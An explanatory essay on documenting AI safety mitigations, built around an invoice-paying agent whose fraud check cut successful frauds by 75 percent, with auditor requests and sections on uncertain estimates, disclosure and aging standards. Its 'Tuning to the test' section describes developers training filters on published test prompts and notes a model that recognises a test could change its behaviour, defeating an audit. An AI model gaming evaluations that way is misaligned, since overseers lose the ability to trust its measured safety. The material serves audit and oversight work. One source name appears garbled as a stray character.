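Suppose a company sells an AI agent that pays invoices for 200,000 small businesses. Thieves send false invoices, and the agent sometimes pays them. The company adds a check that compares the bank details on each invoice with those on earlier invoices and asks the customer to confirm any change. It then announces, "We have taken robust steps to mitigate payment fraud."

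The company has better evidence than it gives in this sentence. For three months it ran the check for a random half of its customers. Thieves succeeded 240 times among the 100,000 customers without the check and 60 times among the 100,000 with it. That is a reduction of 75 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 67 to 81 percent if the frauds were independent.

| Entry | The company's record |
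|---|---|
| Harm | The agent pays a false invoice of any amount |
| People exposed | The 200,000 businesses that use the agent |
| Baseline | The same agent without the check, over the same three months |
| Likelihood or severity | Likelihood only; a fraud still costs $2,000 on average |
| Size of the change | 75% fewer frauds (range 67–81%), or about 480 a year instead of 1,920 |
| Evidence | The random trial, with 240 frauds in one half and 60 in the other |
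| Assumptions | Thieves do not find a way past the check; attempts grow by less than a third; both halves reported fraud equally often |
| Bearer of the remaining risk | Customers, who lose about $960,000 a year and get no refund |
| Expiry | 30 June 2027, or any earlier change to the model or the check |
| Withdrawal | More than 80 successful frauds per 100,000 customers in any quarter |

The company chose 80 because that many frauds would remain if the check prevented only 67 percent of them, the low end of the range. It expects about 120 frauds a quarter across all 200,000 customers, so chance alone would very rarely produce more than 160. If thieves doubled their attempts, the company would have to withdraw the claim even if the check worked as well as before. That is reasonable, because customers would be losing more than they expected from the record.

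The launch post could then read: "In a three-month trial, our new check cut successful invoice fraud by about 75 percent. Customers still bear the remaining losses, about $2,000 per fraud."

An auditor would ask the company for:

- the method it used to split the customers, and the fraud counts for both halves before the trial;
- the fraud reports themselves, with the rule for what counted as a fraud;
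- logs that show the check now runs for every customer;
- permission to send the agent false invoices of the auditor's own design;
- the full list of losses, since an average of $2,000 could hide one of $200,000;
- the contract clause on refunds;
- earlier versions of the record, with the reason for each change.

An auditor could use the counts from before the trial to find an error that the company might miss. Thieves who failed against the checked half may have turned to the unchecked half, which would have inflated the baseline. If the unchecked customers had only 210 frauds in the previous quarter, the true reduction might be nearer 71 percent.

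### When the numbers are guesses

Unlike the record for fraud, a record for a filter against biological weapons would rest on tests and expert opinion, so a critic could reasonably object that any figure in it is falsely precise.

The record should give a range, which can be very wide. If three experts put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.01, 0.5 and 10 percent, their average is about 3.5 percent, almost entirely because of the highest estimate. Publishing all three figures would be more honest than publishing the average, and much more informative than writing "low". Campos and colleagues also allow developers to describe severity in words when they cannot measure it, as long as they give the probability as a number.

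Such a range may still be useless for making a decision. If the tolerance is 1 percent, two of the three experts would approve the release and the third would not, and nobody could tell from the record whom to believe. Aviation does not offer much help. At the American limit, a fleet of 10,000 aircraft that each flew 3,000 hours a year would average one failure every 33 years. Engineers do not wait that long, because they can calculate the figure from the measured failure rates of the parts. Nobody can yet divide a language model into parts like that, so Westover's complaint that risk assessment for AI is not a mature science still holds.

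### Tuning to the test

A developer that must meet a score might train its filter on the published test prompts. The filter might then stop 99 percent of those prompts but only 80 percent of new ones. Attackers who write new prompts would get through 20 percent of the time, twenty times the published failure rate of 1 percent.

Auditors can write their own prompts and report the results alongside those from the developer's test, because a large gap suggests that the developer has tuned its filter to the test. Counts of actual harm are harder to manipulate than test scores, but a company can still lower them by narrowing its definition of fraud, so the auditor in the example asks for the counting rule.

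An auditor usually has to send test prompts through the developer's computers, so the developer's staff can see a secret test once it has been used, unless they have no access to the logs. A model that recognises the test could also change its behaviour, which would defeat the audit even if the developer were honest. 卜 reports that OpenAI's guidelines require staff to track whether models do this.

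### What attackers could learn

Some entries in a detailed record would help the people the mitigation is meant to stop, and a developer may object to the record for that reason. A thief who knew that the check compares bank details, for example, would try to change those details at the source. But the thief would gain little from learning that the check stops 75 percent of frauds, and could estimate that figure anyway by sending a few dozen invoices.

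The company can therefore publish the harm, the size of the change, who bears the remaining risk and the expiry date, and show the sensitive evidence only to auditors. Developers have begun to give outsiders this kind of access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The protocols cover secure on-site workspace, disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and the timing of publication. Bank supervisors have long placed examiners inside large banks, and *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes the same for AI companies.

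Confidential access works only if the public learns enough from the auditor. At a minimum, the auditor should publish a verdict on each of the ten entries, such as "confirmed", "not confirmed" or "not examined", and say where the company removed something. A reader could then see that the auditor had confirmed the test results but had never seen the risk model.

The public would still have to trust the auditor, which is harder when the developer chooses the auditor, can end the arrangement and decides what is too sensitive to publish. Illinois's ban on financial ties will help, but a small group of specialists may still hesitate to offend one of the few companies they can study. Public funding, or a regulator that assigned auditors to companies, would reduce this problem, but outsiders still wouldn't know what redacted passages contain.

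### Terms that age

Anthropic's voluntary policy went from version 3.0 to 3.4 in five months of 2026, while ISO reviews its standards every five years. A vocabulary based on today's safeguards might be out of date before people agree on it.

Terms for effects should last longer than terms for techniques. "Likelihood", "severity" and "baseline" applied to factory machines long before language models existed, and they will apply to future safeguards. A standard could therefore fix the ten entries and leave tests and thresholds to the records, which expire. If a test became too easy, the developer would replace it at the next renewal without waiting for a standards committee.

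Replacing a test makes it harder to follow a risk over time. If one record shows a filter stopping 95 percent of attacks in an old test, and the next shows it stopping 70 percent in a harder one, readers cannot tell whether the protection got better or worse. The developer can make the results easier to compare by running both tests once on the same filter, but this works poorly when the old test has become so easy that every filter stops nearly all the attacks.

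A record also cannot cover a harm that nobody has thought of. Campos and colleagues recommend open-ended red-teaming, by outsiders as well as staff, to find dangers that the risk models missed. Each danger the red-teamers find can have its own record, but nobody can tell an auditor how many remain undiscovered.
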